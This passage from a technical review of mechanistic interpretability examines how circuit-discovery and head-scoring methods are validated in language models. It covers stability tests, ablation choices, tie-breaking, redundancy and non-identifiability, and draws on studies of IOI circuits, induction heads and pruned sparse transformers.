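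The connections that Wang and colleagues claimed are in bold, and each ranks above the other roles in its row. The method uses the same settings for every task, so Chen and colleagues did not fit it to these labels.

The order of the layers limits some of the percentages. Only one of the three name movers, 10.0, has other name movers in an earlier layer, so name movers could appear at most 33% of the time, and they reached that maximum. For induction heads feeding other induction heads, the maximum is 25%. The first two rows give the most convincing comparison because they involve the same S-inhibition heads and name movers. The S-inhibition heads rank first for queries but tenth for keys, and depth cannot explain that difference.

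The duplicate token result covers only one head, 3.0, because Chen and colleagues left layer 0 out of these rankings and the other two duplicate token heads are in that layer. Some ranks get worse when they include layer 0.

A second experiment shows why layer 0 causes trouble. Chen and colleagues measured how much less often each component appeared in the rankings when they replaced the IOI prompts with "ABC" prompts, in which no name repeats. In layers 2 to 6, the frequency fell by 30 to 70 percentage points for components from the claimed connections. It fell by at most 19 points for the strongest other components. In layer 0, the frequency barely changed for either group, so the two duplicate token heads there still ranked about as often when there was no duplicate to detect. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer 0 works like a constant that contributes to every prompt.

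The S-inhibition heads, the claimed components in layers 7 and 8, lost only about 15 points. That loss is within the range of the other components, so the ABC comparison does not single these heads out, although the rankings do.

### Separating two kinds of copying

Feucht and colleagues tested two roles against each other to separate heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word, which they call concept induction heads.

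They patched each head into a prompt where the text to be copied was missing and measured which tokens became more likely. For the token score, they used random tokens and recorded the rise in the probability of the next token. For the concept score, they used multi-token names and phrases, patched the position before the first token, and recorded the rise in the probability of the second. A head that makes a token more likely two steps ahead may be carrying the whole word. As a check, they also measured the effect two steps ahead in random tokens, where the largest effects were at least three times smaller.

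In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Feucht and colleagues ablated the top heads from each ranking and gave the models lists of words to copy or convert. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token heads ruined the model's ability to copy random tokens but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Ablating the concept heads had the opposite effect. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern, because each ablation spared the tasks the other ruined. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results for token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

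The heads' roles came from the scores themselves, not from independent labels. But the ablation test used different tasks from the scoring, so its result is not merely circular. The separation between token and concept heads is also incomplete, since head 11.2 in Llama-2-7B has the third-highest token score but also attends strongly to the ends of words, as concept heads do.

Testing only two roles leaves out function vector heads, which carry information about which task the model should do, such as translating into Italian. Like ablating concept heads, ablating these heads makes the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score is also the strongest function vector head. Ablation on these tasks therefore cannot separate the two roles. Feucht and colleagues separated them by patching the heads' outputs between translation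 prompts in different languages. Patching concept heads changed which word the model produced but not its language, and patching function vector heads did the reverse.

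## Checking that scores change only when they should

Testing a metric on heads with known roles requires reliable labels, which few models have. A sensitivity test only requires knowing whether a change affects the mechanism. Scores should stay about the same when the researcher draws new prompts from the same task, rewords them, changes the random seed or reorders tied heads, because none of these changes affects the mechanism. Scores should change when the researcher switches to a task that doesn't use the mechanism or removes the mechanism from the network.

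A metric needs to pass both kinds of test. The table gives invented scores for one S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name in the IOI task.

| Change | Should the score change? | Metric A | Metric B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original prompts) | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New sample of prompts | No | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Reworded prompts | No | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| New random seed for the corrupted prompts | No | 0.60 | 0.58 |
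| Prompts in which no name repeats | Yes | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Ablation of the heads that detect the repetition | Yes | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Metric A's score for the head stays the same under the changes that should not matter, but also when there is no repetition for the head to act on. The size of the head's output weights would behave this way, because it depends on neither the prompts nor the other heads. Metric B moves by up to 0.05 when it should stay constant, much less than its fall of at least 0.52 when the mechanism has nothing to act on. A researcher who tested only the changes that should not matter would prefer A, because it is perfectly stable under them.

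### Drawing the prompts again

Researchers usually test stability with the bootstrap. They draw N prompts with replacement from a dataset of N prompts, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. They then run the whole method on this new dataset and repeat the process many times.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with 100 bootstrap datasets for attribution patching with integrated gradients. They used three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index:

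J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Identical circuits have J = 1, and circuits with no edges in common have J = 0. The study also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Source of variation | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap datasets | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same kind of source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
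| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Part of the instability comes from the effects themselves, which vary from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With plain attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging removes much of this noise. Over 100 prompts, an edge's average score is accurate to about 10% even if its standard deviation equals its mean. But the cut-off brings back some instability, because an edge just above it in one sample can fall just below it in the next. Méloux and colleagues accept that a few borderline edges could explain some of their results.

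The differences between the rows are harder to interpret. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than to sampling noise. But a new dataset of the same size contains about as much sampling noise as a bootstrap dataset, so it should not produce much more stable circuits. The datasets may have differed in size or variety. The error for paraphrased prompts is also low partly because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, on which the circuits in one Llama model had errors of about 0.75.

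Many of these circuits also performed poorly. In the same Llama model, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is weak evidence about how stable better circuits are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports similarly poor circuits on its copying task. In the four larger models, circuits from attribution patching with integrated gradients had accuracies of 0.02 to 0.15, compared with 0.88 to 0.96 for ACDC circuits of the same size.

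The method's settings also affected the results, much as the source of attention did for visual heads. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of attribution patching on the greater-than task. Six had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but two of these six produced circuits that shared few edges with the median circuit (Jaccard index below 0.1).

### How much overlap is enough

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a mean Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. This threshold is strict for small circuits. If two seven-edge circuits differ in a single edge, they share six of their eight distinct edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.75.

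For large circuits the same threshold can be lenient. Two random sets of k components from a pool of n have an expected overlap of about

J ≈ k / (2n − k)

This is close to zero for seven edges out of 32,000. For sets that each contain 70% of the pool, it is 0.54.

The choice of component may explain why another test of the same method gave much better results. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. Its test scored whole heads and MLP layers instead of edges, on IOI and greater-than in six models. Across three random seeds, the mean Jaccard index was between 0.80 and 0.92 in all 12 cases. There are far fewer heads and MLP layers than edges, so a circuit tends to contain a larger share of them, and two circuits will overlap more by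 chance.

A comparison between conditions also needs the overlap within each condition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted separate circuits for copying rare and common words, although the copying rule is the same for both. In Pythia-1.4B, repeated extractions from the same frequency band had a mean J of 0.385, so the mean J of 0.366 between different bands is weak evidence for two mechanisms.

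These circuits also worked interchangeably. A circuit tested on prompts from another draw of the same band kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy on average. The researchers recommend extracting the circuit several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. For four of the five models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions (four bands and a mixed control) recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

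### Breaking ties between heads

The order of tied heads can determine the result even when the prompts and scores are fixed. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with eight layers of 128 heads to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. For each network, they selected the ten heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit.

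The two lists had a mean Jaccard index of 0.666 on examples that both networks solved and 0.554 on near misses. However, many heads had equal counts, and the software broke these ties by list position. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.028 and 0.027, respectively.

Suppose, for example, that in each network two heads have three connections and the other 1,022 have one, and that the two leading heads are different in each network. The software fills the remaining eight places in the top ten from the top of its list, so both networks get the same eight heads. The two top tens then share 8 of 12 heads, for a J of 0.67, even though no head scored above the rest in both networks.

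A high overlap between these networks would have been surprising anyway, because heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training. Unless two networks start from the same weights, there is no reason to expect head 5 in one to match head 5 in the other. In a second analysis, Sheng and Fu scored individual weights and added up the scores for each head, which left no ties at the cut-off. The overlap was 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance. The scores were still informative within each network, because ablating the top-ranked weights did more damage than the average matched random control in 16 of 18 cases.

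Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline, and their own results show why the baseline matters. When they extracted a circuit twice from the same network and compared groups of connections, J was between 0.78 and 0.80, close to the proposed threshold for stability. But at 75% sparsity, random groups of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

### How the type of ablation changes faithfulness

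A circuit's faithfulness score can change even when its components do not, because the score depends on what replaces everything outside the circuit. Seth and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues (2024) with showing that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Their own results on IOI in GPT-2 small are an example. Both scores in the table are 1 for a circuit that matches the full model and 0 for one that does no better than the model on corrupted prompts.

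| Discovery method | Rest of the network takes values from corrupted prompts | Rest of the network zeroed | Published heads found, out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| With integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| With an adaptive integration path | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| IBCircuit (a trained mask) | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
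| Contextual decomposition | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

The version with an adaptive path ties for first under resample ablation and comes fifth under zero ablation. This may be because its circuit leaves out components whose average output the rest of the network relies on, and zero ablation removes that output. MLP layers took 12 of the top 15 places in contextual decomposition's ranking, which may be why its circuit does so well under zero ablation.

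The scale can also distort this comparison. If the corrupted prompts reverse the right answer, the logit difference goes from positive to equally negative, and a network that outputs nothing useful falls halfway between the two. An empty circuit would then score about 0.5 under zero ablation. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to a different problem, which is that its set of edges can be any size but is converted into a fixed number of components.

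The choice of ablation also affects whether circuits look specialised. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* added the edges found in only one frequency band's circuit to the core of edges shared by all conditions. Specialised edges should improve accuracy more on prompts from their own band than on prompts from other bands. Each cell gives the accuracy gain on the same band, followed by the average gain on other bands.

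| Model | Resample ablation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 | 0.115 / 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

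Under resample ablation, the edges have a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band. The paper attributes this advantage to the ablation method because it disappears under zero ablation. That explanation is convincing only for Pythia-160M, because zero ablation reduced the three larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left the added edges almost nothing to improve. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models is larger than under resample ablation, although it isn't statistically significant. The data support the more modest conclusion that most of the gain carries over to other bands.

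### Keeping whole components or only the selected edges

The same shared core's accuracy depended heavily on the level of evaluation. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level, where the researcher keeps only the selected edges, and from 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level, where the researcher keeps all outgoing edges from the components where the selected edges start.

The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and widest in the largest, Pythia-1.4B. A researcher using only source-level evaluation would conclude that the core explains nearly all of the copying in that model. At the edge level, the core retains only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Both numbers can be correct, but they apply to different circuits, and the source-level circuit includes edges that the discovery method rejected.

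### Unit tests for a mechanism

None of the stability tests would expose metric A in the invented example. For that, the researcher needs a change that should alter the score. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes a set of "mechanistic unit tests" that combines both kinds of change. Applied to a circuit for IOI, the four tests could look like this:

- Nuisance rewrites: replace "store" with "market" or change the object from an apple to a book. Ablating the circuit should still damage the answer.
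- Matched negatives: use prompts of the same length and style in which the task does not require the mechanism. Ablation should now have little effect.
- Off-target damage: ablate the circuit and measure other abilities, such as subject-verb agreement. They should survive.
- Cheap baselines: spend the same budget on components chosen by a simple rule, for example the 26 heads with the largest weights. The circuit should have a better combination of target effect and off-target damage.

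The paper's case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, found that measuring only the target effect can hide lexical and negation failures. For example, a supposed circuit for positive sentiment might respond to the word "good" and so react the same way to "not good", which prompts with plain positive reviews would not reveal.

Testing at a single intervention strength can also be misleading, as the steering results for visual heads suggested. The paper therefore plots target effect against off-target damage at a range of strengths and calls the result a specificity frontier. Suppose that fully ablating a circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points on IOI and 20 on other tasks, while ablating it at half strength lowers accuracy by 45 points on IOI and 2 on other tasks. The circuit looks quite specific at half strength but not at full strength. Ablating a baseline chosen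 by weight size might cause the same 45-point drop on IOI only if it also lowers accuracy on other tasks by 15 points.

Rewriting a prompt can change what the mechanism has to do, in which case the score may rightly change too. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts that challenge the assumptions of its supposed algorithm. For instance, the algorithm is supposed to drop the repeated name, which leaves no answer if both names appear twice. They concluded that circuits may be more flexible than researchers had recognised. A score that changes on such prompts may therefore be accurate, and if it stays the same, the description of the algorithm may be too narrow.

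A matched negative may also leave part of the mechanism active. Prompts with no repeated name, like the ABC controls for IOI, contain nothing for duplicate token heads to detect, but name movers may still copy a name. The researcher should therefore predict the change in score separately for each role.

### Testing whether a method can detect a real difference

Sheng and Fu ran this kind of test on their proofs, some of which need a single logical rule while others combine several. They found the components that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuit for any of its individual rules. In the network with 75% of its weights at zero, ablating these components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 0.975 to between 0.295 and 0.940, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 0.995 or higher.

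The lack of off-target damage is good evidence that the components are specific to combining rules, but the effect was small on at least one task. Sheng and Fu also compared subsets of these components with equal-budget sets of other circuit components matched on type, layer and score, and found that the subsets' advantage depended on the task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports as its main result that rare and common words do not involve different computations. A method too crude to detect any difference would have produced the same result, so the researchers added a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one for copying from the prompt and the other for ignoring the prompt and using a memorised pairing of tokens. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the trained models. The discovery method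 then found circuits for the two rules that differed in both structure and function. This makes the negative result for word frequency more credible, although a difference between frequency bands could be much subtler than the one between copying and memory.

### Stable circuits that are barely specific

Seth and colleagues compared circuits with random subgraphs of equal size and found that stability and specificity do not always occur together. These are their IOI results for circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients. The last column is the circuit's performance divided by that of the random subgraphs.

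| Model | Stability (mean Jaccard) | Faithfulness, resample ablation | Circuit relative to random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.803 | 1.000 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.896 | 0.914 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.833 | 1.000 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 1.000 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.856 | 1.000 | Random scored zero or below |
| Phi-2 | 0.879 | 0.977 | 3.2 |

On the greater-than task, the random subgraphs scored zero or below in all six models, while the circuits scored above zero. The weak case is IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where random subgraphs reach about 83% of the circuit's performance, even though the circuit is perfectly faithful and passes the 0.8 stability threshold.

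The ratios are only a rough guide to how much better the other circuits are. They use raw performance, so a random score close to zero can make the ratio very large. They also leave out the spread across random draws, so a reader can't tell whether Gemma's ratio of 1.2 is within the normal range for random subgraphs.

A circuit can also beat random subgraphs because it contains components that nearly every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests for this by comparing circuits across tasks. It calls a circuit consistent if mostly the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if it differs meaningfully from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific, because circuits for different tasks contained largely the same MLP layers. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were specific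 but not consistent.

Researchers would therefore choose whole components if they measured only consistency, but neurons if they measured only specificity. Comparing circuits across tasks also provides a reference point for stability scores. If circuits found on different samples of one task have an overlap of 0.85, and their overlap with the circuit for an unrelated task is 0.80, most of their stability comes from components that the tasks share. Removing those components and recomputing the overlap between samples would show whether the task-specific part is also stable.

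## What a failed check reveals

When a metric fails a check, the problem may lie in the metric, the data, the answer key or the claim the researcher wanted to support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes that need different remedies.

### Four failure modes

Estimation error is variation caused by the particular sample of prompts, random seed or choice of settings. It also includes failure to correct for multiple tests. More data and standard statistics usually fix it.

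Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly. Suppose a researcher looks for circuits of at most 20 whole attention heads, but the mechanism uses a small part of each of 80 heads. No 20-head circuit will be faithful, however well the metric ranks the heads. The researcher has to allow larger circuits or score smaller components, such as learned features.

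Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. More data of the same kind cannot show which one is right, because all of the explanations are consistent with that data.

A mismatch occurs when the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another. For example, if a probe can read a word's part of speech from the activations, the information is present, but testing the claim that the network uses it requires an intervention.

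The paper describes these failures with a single formula. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be after ablating a certain head. The error of the explanation is

L(e) = average over questions q of the distance between the network's answer and e's answer

Misspecification means that every permitted explanation has a high L, while non-identifiability means that several explanations tie for the lowest L. Estimation error is inaccuracy from measuring L on a limited number of questions and prompts. A mismatch means that the questions in the average have little to do with the claim.

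Estimation error and non-identifiability can look alike, since both make the discovered circuit change from one run to the next. Adding prompts helps to tell them apart. If one circuit is slightly more faithful than another, it will score higher more consistently as prompts are added, whereas two equally faithful circuits will each keep scoring higher about half the time.

### From a pattern of results to a likely cause

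| Result | Likely cause | Example | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beats uniform random sets but not layer-matched ones | The metric tracks depth | A head's layer number has an AUROC of 0.68 on the IOI circuit, but 0.5 within layers | Compare heads within each layer, in several models |
| Beats random heads but confuses roles | The metric tracks general importance | Adler and colleagues' deviation score ranks heads with several functions near the top | Compute the AUROC for each pair of roles, keeping the sign of the scores |
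| Scores a random-weight model as highly as the trained one | The score reflects the data or the architecture | Heap and colleagues' interpretability scores overlapped for trained and random models | Randomise one part at a time, as Korznikov and colleagues did with frozen autoencoders that nearly matched trained ones on probing |
| Passes on known-circuit models but fails on natural ones | The test models are unrealistic, or the answer key is wrong | InterpBench's IOI circuit has no negative or backup name movers | Ablate the components on which the metric and the key disagree |
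| Matches random sets only under strong interventions | The intervention is too coarse | None of Kadir and Sonntag's 12 head-sets beat random steering at full strength, but three of four did in a small pilot at low strength | Repeat at several strengths, with enough random sets |
| Gives unstable results | There is too little data, or many scores are tied | Sheng and Fu saw an overlap of 0.666 fall to 0.028 after breaking ties at random | Add prompts and break ties at random; if the circuits still vary, test for redundancy |
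| Gives a low score to a component that should matter | Another component does the same job | Backup name movers take over when the name movers are gone | Ablate components in groups, and patch in both directions |

A metric can fail a check because it tracks depth, general importance or the structure of the text instead of the property it is meant to measure. Adding prompts would make its score more precise, but still misleading.

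The causes in the table are only likely ones. A metric can also fail a layer-matched comparison because too few components remain to sample from. In that case, the chosen set may still score well above the average random set, and the researcher needs to test the metric on more models rather than find a new metric.

When a metric passes on known-circuit models and fails on natural ones, either the metric or the answer key for the natural models may be wrong. Ablating the components on which they differ can help to determine which. Suppose the metric selects ten heads that the key omits, and omits ten that the key includes. If ablating the metric's ten heads together damages the behaviour and ablating the key's ten does not, the key is probably wrong.

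It helps to plan such a test before seeing the scores. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) first proposes a group of heads that tend to be active together and predicts how ablating them will change the model's behaviour. It then ablates the group and compares the damage with the damage from ablating five matched sets of random heads. Making the prediction first makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away, but five random sets are too few for a significant rank p-value.

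### When either of two paths is enough

The table's last row describes redundancy, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals X.

If a researcher ablates node A by setting it to 0, the output stays the same because node B still carries the input. Ablating B alone also changes nothing. A metric based on ablating single components therefore scores both nodes zero, the same as a node that does nothing. The researcher has to ablate both nodes together to see that they matter.

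There are four possible circuits, depending on which nodes the researcher keeps. The table shows the output of each, with the other nodes set to 0. In the last two columns, X is 0 and the researcher forces one node to 1. Forcing a node outside the circuit has no effect on the circuit's output.

| Nodes kept | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
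| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary faithfulness uses only the columns for X = 0 and X = 1, where three of the circuits score perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats the two alike can break it. Interventions on single nodes do determine which circuit to choose, because only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network in every column.

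A component's score also depends on the direction of patching. If the clean input is X = 1 and the corrupted input is X = 0, putting the clean value of A into the corrupted run restores the output completely, so A scores 1. Putting the corrupted value of A into the clean run does not change the output, so A scores 0. If the output required both nodes to be 1, these scores would be reversed. A large difference between the two scores is therefore a reason to test components in groups.

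This is harder in a language model. A researcher could ablate all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small one pair at a time, but the model has about 540 million pairs of edges. Redundant paths may also be active only on some prompts. The paper calls it an open problem to find interventions that would separate these paths.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted every explanation that met the field's usual criteria in networks small enough to search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in that network on its own, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly.

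They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. A neuron can have more than one valid interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes AND if only 2 counts as "on", but OR if 1 does too. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each.

Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements of these steps that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm, so the search did not single out one algorithm.

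When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Apart from added noise, XOR has only four distinct inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong circuit. A language task has many more possible inputs, which might rule out more circuits. Training the small networks on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why.

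### Two circuits for IOI with little in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for the same problem in pretrained language models. Its method trains a mask that keeps as few of the network's edges as possible while preserving performance on the task, then repeats the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, for an index of 1.9%, so the circuits overlap about twice as much as expected by chance, even though the search penalised overlap. The paper describes the overlap as close to chance.

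In 20 searches, the same 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Twenty random edge sets the size of these circuits would almost certainly share no edges, though the paper treats the overlap as negligible. The 11 edges alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. The circuits seem to share a small core, while their other edges vary from run to run.

The paper's argument against a core starts with three of the 11 edges, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. This chain alone is right 86.7% of the time.

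| Edges of the chain removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

None of these edges would appear to matter if each were ablated alone, as in the two-path network. But parallel paths cannot explain the whole pattern, because the edges form one chain, and cutting a chain in one place should do nearly as much damage as cutting it in two places. This table is puzzling as evidence for redundancy until someone explains why a single cut does much less damage.

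The search found no good IOI circuit without the three edges, except when the task was split by the order of the names. In each half, the right answer is always in the same place, so a circuit could succeed by always picking the first name, or always the second, without detecting which one repeats. The circuits found this way are therefore weak evidence that the model can do the full task without those edges.

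The chain may also use a shortcut. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover. The three-edge circuit gives this head no input for its queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every position. If it lowers the logit of each name it attends to, it will lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. This would explain how a head that normally works against the correct answer can produce it alone. It would also mean the circuit solves the task in a way the full model does not.

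Most of the paper's circuits only have to rank two names correctly with everything else set to zero, which is a lenient test. A stricter test makes the circuits more alike. With another mask-training method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when training rewarded only the right answer, and 0.340 when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution. The paper suggests that training to match the whole distribution keeps edges that have little to do with the task. The result is also consistent with the two-path network, where fewer explanations meet a stricter requirement.

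Even so, 0.340 is far from the value a unique circuit would give, and other methods' results vary too. ACDC normally tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When the researchers changed this order, at the same threshold and with resample ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common. This variation comes from the search order, so sampling noise cannot explain it.

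The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If the right name leads by 3 logits, a circuit can shift every logit by up to 1.5 without changing the answer. A model has so many possible sets of edges that some with little overlap should add up to nearly the same logits. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist and proves that both preserve the answer, so the evidence that they exist comes from the counting argument and the experiments.

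### Why low overlap may not be the metric's fault

An answer key usually lists one circuit. If the model has several, a metric can fail the check by identifying a different one. In the two-path network, if the key contains only A and the metric scores B higher, the metric's AUROC is 0, even though B performs the task equally well.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow assumes a single mechanism. The researcher collects one dataset for a task and runs a method that returns one circuit. If the model handles two kinds of prompt differently, that circuit may mix the two mechanisms and describe neither well.

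The metric and the key may also describe different things. Sheng and Fu distinguish a compact core that preserves the prediction from an extended graph that adds components for reading, writing and routing information. Both can be correct, but a metric that finds the core will miss much of a key based on the extended graph.

In *CircuitKIT* (2026), the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, contextual decomposition found an IOI circuit that was faithful but contained none of the published heads. The circuit may be a second mechanism, or it may score well because it keeps MLP layers that nearly every task needs. It would have to beat random circuits with the same MLP layers before it could count as a second mechanism.

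*All Circuits Lead to Rome* extends this criticism to benchmarks with built-in circuits, because they also count only one circuit as correct. The criticism is weaker for InterpBench, because its strict training should keep components outside the intended circuit from carrying the input information a second circuit would need. A low score on an InterpBench network is therefore stronger evidence against the metric than a low score on a network whose circuit was mapped by hand.

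Circuits with different edges can still share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* swapped internal activations between prompts with rare and common words and found them interchangeable, although the circuits for those prompts differed. The paper attributes the difference to ACDC selecting among redundant edges, where small differences in the prompts can change which edges it selects. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results in all five models. A researcher with a low overlap score can run the same kind of swap between the metric's circuit and the key before concluding that either is wrong.

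### Interpretable circuits that the model does not use

Passing the checks can also mislead. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to obtain small circuits for narrow tasks. The circuits are easy to read, and a replication confirmed that they are usually smaller than circuits from ordinary models with the same task performance. But it also found several signs that the circuits did not match what the models were doing.

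The first sign of a problem was that pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The models had to complete a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no ordinary text would teach them. The circuit had about 30 nodes (single activation values) and was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Pruning had created a new behaviour by removing some of the model's parts and keeping others.

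In one circuit for the real task, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. The circuit worked because the only values it kept were large for names and close to zero elsewhere. Pruning could also change a node's role. One node was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the circuit.

A third task tested whether the circuits generalised. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right answer was the pronoun for the first person, here "him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 performed well on these prompts. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

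The choice of ablation may partly explain these failures, because the replication used zero ablation and Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The rescaling of the residual stream before the logits may also contribute. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the model scales it up more, which can exaggerate the effect of a few nodes. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model and worse in another. The results are evidence against this way of pruning, but they don't settle whether sparse training makes networks easier to understand.

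A circuit of this kind could easily beat random circuits and still be wrong about the model. Testing its faithfulness on new kinds of prompts can expose the error, as can comparing each component's activity inside the circuit with its activity in the full model. Running the discovery method on a nonsense task shows how much the search can achieve when there is no mechanism to find. Ablating many different subsets of the components outside the circuit prevents the circuit from depending on one convenient combination of removals.

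### Whether to expect one true circuit

Non-identifiability can be more or less serious, depending on what an explanation is for. On the realist view, a network implements a particular algorithm, and a good metric should find the parts that carry it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists still have to deal with non-identifiability, because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. In the two-path network, that evidence exists and shows that both paths are part of the mechanism.

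On the pragmatist view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the network, and several can be good at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions from different basic quantities. The Dead Salmons paper favours the pragmatist view, but adds that a useful explanation still needs a random baseline and a measure of uncertainty.

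The choice affects which check a metric has to pass. A metric that finds only A is good enough for predicting the two-path network's output, but switching the behaviour off requires finding B as well, because removing only A leaves the behaviour unchanged.
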